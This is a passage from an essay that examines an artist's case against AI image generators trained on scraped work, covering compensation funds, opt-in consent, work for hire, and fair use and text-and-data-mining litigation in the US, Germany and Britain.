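There is precedent for destroying a model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. But Zapata's point about downloaded copies counts against his own remedy. An order could destroy the models that companies keep on their own servers, but Stable Diffusion would survive on other people's computers, so the rule would be toughest on companies that had kept their models closed.

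### How much would artists get?

Suppose the companies paid $100 million into a fund and shared it equally among the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B:

$$\frac{\$100{,}000{,}000}{5{,}850{,}000{,}000}\approx \$0.017$$

That is about 1.7 cents per image, so the illustrator with 300 works would get $5.13. The fund would need $19.5 billion to pay her $1,000 on the same terms. The result depends heavily on who counts as affected. If only the 120 million images in LAION-Aesthetics counted, the original $100 million would pay 83 cents per image, and she would get $250, provided all her works were among them.

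Zapata made a similar complaint about the "contributor funds" set up by companies such as the stock-picture agency Shutterstock. He told the FTC that the funds paid "actual fractions of a penny per used image" for a creator's life's work, to build a tool that would compete with the creator forever. His own proposed fee would also pay each person very little unless it were large or went to far fewer people.

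A fee per generation could go to fewer people if someone could work out whose pictures had contributed to each result. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), from researchers at Sony AI, lists the difficulty of tracing outputs to training data among the reasons owners have so little control. Archer was more hopeful and expected good methods by 2027 or 2028. In his essay, Zapata suggested a royalty whenever a generator uses an artist's images or name. A royalty for names would be simple because the company can see the prompt, but it would mostly pay artists who were already famous enough for people to type their names.

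Zapata said that without opt-in, creators would have no real negotiating leverage. Opt-in would let artists turn down a bad fee, but it wouldn't guarantee them a decent one. One illustrator among millions still has little to bargain with, because a developer can usually do without her.

### When the studio says yes

Opt-in may not protect artists who do work for hire. If the law requires the copyright owner's permission, a studio that owns an artist's pictures can opt them in even if the artist would have refused.

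Zapata saw this problem and told the FTC that training on work for hire needs its own regulation. Without it, he expected predatory contracts to "run rampant", since visual artists have no strong union to resist them. At the same event, the screenwriter John August asked for a more specific rule that would require developers to get the artist's consent even when the artist doesn't hold the copyright.

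August's rule would close the gap but complicate ownership. A frame of an animated film may include work by dozens of people, and one refusal could keep the studio from using it. Studios could also make consent a condition of getting the job, so the rule would need to forbid that or let artists bargain as a group. Without such protection, opt-in is mainly a right for companies and for artists who own their work.

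### Are consent-based generators good enough?

In the essay, Zapata also said the developer of a consent-based generator could add pictures it had made or commissioned. He thought the result would still be "fascinating and effective".

CommonCanvas gave early support for this. In 2023 Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained a family of generators on about 70 million Creative Commons images, which anyone may use under certain conditions. Most had no useful captions, so the researchers had another model write them. When people compared the pictures, the largest generator did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, although it was trained on roughly 3% as much image data. However, the captioning model had learned partly from scraped images, so the project still relied partly on scraping. A photographer who chose a Creative Commons licence years earlier also hadn't necessarily imagined this use, so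 a strict believer in consent might reject such licences, although Zapata accepts them.

Adobe used the idea in a commercial product in 2023 with Firefly, which it said it had trained on its stock-picture library, openly licensed work and public-domain work. Some contributors to the library complained that they had never agreed to help build a generator. Adobe relied on the terms they had accepted and paid them a bonus. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, because contributors had uploaded such pictures to the library. Some of these came from Midjourney, which was trained on scraped work, although Adobe had advertised Firefly as the clean alternative to such models.

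Other companies have followed, including Bria, which trains its generators on licensed images. Adobe built Firefly into Photoshop, so consent-based or at least licensed generators are good enough for some professional work. This doesn't prove that they can match the best 2026 models trained on scraped images, which are far better than Stable Diffusion 2. Zapata was too confident when he said on Marketplace that an ethical version could do "every good or noble thing" people hope for, but his opponents can't reasonably say that image generators wouldn't exist without scraping.

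### Would artists keep their jobs?

As generators trained without scraped art get better, opt-in protects artists' work less. A reader commenting on Zapata's essay at Parka Blogs pointed out that if courts banned training on copyrighted pictures, companies could use uncopyrighted ones and hire artists to make more. A client who wants a cheap book cover may not care how the generator was trained.

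Opt-in can't prevent this, because each artist controls only her own pictures. CommonCanvas needed only a tiny fraction of the images on the web. If a small minority of artists let a generator train on their work, everyone else has to compete with it, including those who refused. Some will agree, since many artists in the survey by Lovato and colleagues said they didn't need compensation.

Zapata never quite resolves whether opt-in would stop generators from replacing artists. In the essay he calls the generators "replacements for artists", but also says that a consent-based one would have sane constraints and "leave much art to be made by hard working human beings". He doesn't explain why it would. On Marketplace he said he would accept a system that respected owners' rights and "wasn't stepping on people in the market and unfairly using their names". Firefly or something like it could meet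 that standard if he means only that a generator shouldn't trade on artists' names. But if it also mustn't take their commissions, any generator good enough to be useful would probably fail.

The first reading fits his offer to contribute his own pictures. The position is coherent and still gives artists something worth having, but it won't reassure those who mainly worry about making a living. Not all of the artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* thought better consent would settle their ethical concerns.

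Protecting jobs takes a different kind of rule, like the one the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, won in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Under its agreement, studios can't use AI to rewrite a writer's script and can't require writers to use AI, regardless of how the model was trained.

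## Does fair use answer his objection?

Zapata has never set out a detailed argument about fair use. When Marketplace asked him in January 2023 whether artists had any legal recourse, he mostly raised open questions, such as whether training infringes copyright and whether British law would excuse it if American law did. He said the matter would "have its day in court".

Zapata was much surer about justice than about the law. In *The End of Art*, he accused companies of a practice they "will argue is legal but we can all plainly see is not just". He was talking about how companies get their data, but the same distinction applies to fair use. If a practice can be legal and still unjust, a court could rule for the companies without proving him wrong.

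### Data laundering

Zapata objected to data laundering, in which a non-profit gathers pictures under legal privileges that research bodies have and companies lack. A company helps to pay for the work, then builds a commercial product on the result. It is then hard to say who did anything wrong, because the non-profit sold nothing and the company didn't gather the pictures. Zapata pointed out that Stability AI listed LAION next to its own products on its website. He called the arrangement a violation of "the spirit of these research privileges", and said that an ordinary person who copied one of these pictures onto a blog would be taking a legal risk. He later asked the FTC to close this loophole.

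His other example was OpenAI, whose non-profit parent owned a "capped-profit" company. This is a poor example because the passage he quotes from OpenAI's blog is about raising capital, not research exemptions.

The research privileges do exist in European Union law, which has a text and data mining exception that permits copying for automated analysis. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release from a trade body for picture agencies, describes the two parts of Germany's version. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them for patterns, trends and correlations. Copyright holders can opt out, but for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot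 opt out. German lawmakers foresaw something like data laundering, since an organisation loses the research privilege if a company has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

The photographer Robert Kneschke tested these rules by suing LAION. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether the caption fitted the picture. The website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

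The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It relied on the scientific research exception, although many people had expected it to rely on the general one, according to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024). The court also found that Kneschke had not shown the kind of company influence that would have disqualified LAION from the research exception.

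Kneschke lost his appeal in December 2025. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that both exceptions protected LAION. It counted checking a caption against a picture as data mining, so it did not have to decide whether training a generator also counts. It accepted the dataset as applied research even though commercial developers could use it, because open results are available to everyone. The agency's ban was written in ordinary language, and the court found that Kneschke had not shown that a machine could have read it in 2021.

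The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer said that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, and that LAION had compared only one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called this a model example of data mining. The judges may have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice before deciding. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for their decision.

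So far, the German courts have left open the loophole that Zapata wants closed. But their rulings cover only LAION's copies, and Stability AI needs its own legal defence for the copies it made for training. "Laundering" is therefore the wrong word if it means that the data become free of legal risk. The company still benefited, because it got a sorted list of billions of captioned pictures without having to defend how LAION made it.

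The appeal ruling also makes the non-profit less important than Zapata thought. If the general exception covers this work, a company could have compiled the same list itself, so closing the research route would achieve little. Artists would have to rely on opting out, and in this case an agency's refusal in plain words did not count.

Whether the general exception covers training is still unsettled. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered this for language models in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. An Advocate General advises the Court of Justice, which doesn't have to follow the advice. Szpunar thought the question was hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The Court might therefore not answer it.

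### The companies' best argument

American law has no separate data mining exception, so the companies rely on fair use, which courts judge by four factors. Two of these appear to favour the artists. One is the nature of the work, because copyright protects imaginative work more strongly than factual work. The other is the amount copied, since developers copy whole pictures, although judges have often allowed this when the purpose required it. Most of the argument is about the other two, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

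Companies say that training is transformative, meaning that it uses the work for a new purpose. An illustrator paints a picture for people to look at, while a developer copies it to work out how words relate to shapes and colours, and nobody looks at the copy. Google won with a similar argument in two federal appeals courts. In 2007 one found that its thumbnail copies of photographs were probably fair use, and in 2015 another let it scan millions of books to make them searchable.

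Stability AI argued in October 2026 that training a general-purpose model on about 104,000 car photographs was fair use as a matter of law, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The company says the generated pictures share only a "look" with the originals, such as white backgrounds and a certain camera height. It also argues that the photographs' owner sued too late, since Stable Diffusion and its datasets had been public for more than three years. If the court agrees that the suit came too late, many artists who have not yet sued may also have missed the deadline, though a pending class action can pause it for the people it covers. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

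The comparison with search engines has a weakness, because a generated picture can replace the original photograph in a way that a thumbnail can't. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph, and that the new look was not enough to make that use transformative. The companies can reply that Warhol's portrait visibly came from one photograph, while most generated pictures do not come from any one source. A judge who looks only at the copying during training will probably find it transformative, but one who also considers what people use the generator for may not.

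### Does competition count as market harm?

Zapata's complaint that generators "compete directly against those very same people" resembles the fourth fair use factor, but judges ask about the market for the copied work, while he is worried about the people who made it. An illustrator may live on commissions for new pictures. If a publisher generates a cover instead of hiring her, she loses the fee, but people may still buy her old pictures. And if she made those pictures as work for hire, the market that judges consider belongs to her client.

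The theory of market dilution brings fair use closer to his objection. It holds that a flood of generated works can harm the market for the originals even if none of them copies a particular original. The US Copyright Office accepted this theory in its draft report of May 2025, while admitting that it was uncharted territory. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It wrote that making commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing ones, especially after getting them illegally, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". The Office advises on copyright, but its views do not bind judges.

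Two federal judges in California ruled in cases about books the next month, and they disagreed about dilution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He made a version of the art-student argument, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. But he ordered a trial over the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites, according to the legal news service Law360. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

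Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also called the training transformative but thought market harm mattered most. According to *Copyright Law in 2025*, a review by the law firm Baker Donelson, he rejected the comparison with human learning because an AI system can produce so much so quickly. Meta won because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful and showed only that these authors had made the wrong arguments. According to the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (*Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order*, 2026), a claim about how Meta shared pirated books is still open, with a hearing set for February 2027.

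Neither ruling binds a judge in a case about images, and the facts differ in ways that could help either side. Alsup distinguished between books Anthropic had bought and books it had taken from pirate sites. Developers neither bought the pictures on artists' portfolio pages nor took them from a pirate library, so his distinction doesn't settle how to treat those pictures. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not complain that users had received copies of their books, whereas image generators do occasionally produce near-copies.

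Artists may also have better evidence of dilution, since most of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed said they had already lost opportunities to earn. A court would want more evidence than that, such as a fall in licence sales for the plaintiffs' own pictures.

Licensing is another difference. Both judges refused to count the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training, because counting them would assume that authors had a right to charge for that use. The Copyright Office would count lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. A licensing market for pictures already exists, since Adobe and Shutterstock pay their contributors, though not much.

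Most artists could not expect a settlement like Anthropic's, which covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time. Many illustrators never register their pictures, and Americans generally have to register a work before they can sue over it.

### Where the image cases stand

Artists including Karla Ortiz filed their own class action, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in January 2023. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims continue. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, he noted that some of these claims depend on whether the models contain the artists' works in some form. He left that question for summary judgment, where a judge can decide issues without a trial.

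The court once planned to try the case in September 2026. Orrick has now scheduled the summary judgment hearing for 29 September 2027, with no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing, he will also consider whether the plaintiffs can represent other artists. They are also suing Midjourney under trademark law for falsely suggesting that artists endorsed it. That claim is closer than the copyright claim to Zapata's complaint about the use of artists' names.

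Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025, and Midjourney's defences include fair use, according to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*. The two sides are still exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the court ordered Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos on which it trained versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, and to have someone from the company swear that nothing is missing. The complete copy will go to the studios' lawyers and experts, but not to artists.

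The studios have an easier case than most illustrators, because anyone can recognise Darth Vader in a generated picture. They could win on the pictures Midjourney produces without the court deciding whether the company may train on an unknown artist's portfolio.

In Britain, Getty Images largely lost to Stability AI in November 2025. Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade magazine Press Gazette that Getty had dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The rest of its copyright case failed because the judge ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Getty won a small part of its trademark claim, and its appeal on the copyright point is pending. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*,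 the judge insisted that the order state that Getty had abandoned the other claims, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. Zapata's question about Britain is therefore still unanswered.

In a 2026 case against the music generator Suno, a Munich court took the opposite view of what a model contains. The judges held that Suno's model contained copies of songs because people could get the songs back out of it, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. They also considered American fair use at length and still found that Suno's training in the United States infringed copyright. But Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to take the songs, and most artists' portfolio pages have no such restrictions.

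### What would a win for the companies settle?

A company that wins on fair use could still violate the separate rules on unfair competition. In their 2023 report, FTC staff thought training without consent was especially likely to do so if it exploited a creator's reputation or reduced the value of her "existing or future works". The phrase "future works" could cover the lost commissions that copyright law may miss. But the staff's view does not bind the commissioners or a judge. The staff support it by quoting a 1937 ruling that "a copyright is not a license to engage in unfair competition". That sentence is about a business that owns a copyright, and applying it to one that relies on fair use requires a further argument.

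A win on fair use would show that the company could lawfully train on those works in the United States. It would count against Zapata's use of the word "theft", at least in the legal sense. It could also matter morally, because courts deciding fair use weigh the value of a new use against the harm to creators. If both sides brought good evidence and the court found no harm to the market for illustration, Zapata's claim about competition would look weaker. A win like Meta's would show much less, because the authors in that case lost for lack of evidence.

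A fair use ruling cannot settle whether the developer should have asked permission. The defence is for people who don't have permission, so a judge can accept it without deciding whether they should have sought it. Giving credit is also not one of the four fair use factors.

Using someone's work can be dishonest even when copyright allows it, as when a writer puts his own name on a poem from 1800. So a defender of the companies would go too far in arguing that artists control their published pictures only because of copyright law, and that nobody wrongs them by doing what it allows. But that argument does challenge Zapata's appeal to what "we can all plainly see". Many people do not see it, including a federal judge who thought training was like teaching children to write. If copyright doesn't support Zapata, he has to argue that it is unfair to use people's work to compete with them, even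 when the law allows it.

Zapata would need that argument even if the companies lost in court. Anthropic paid for taking books from pirate sites, not for training on them without asking. And if Disney beats Midjourney, Disney could still train a generator on pictures its illustrators made as work for hire.
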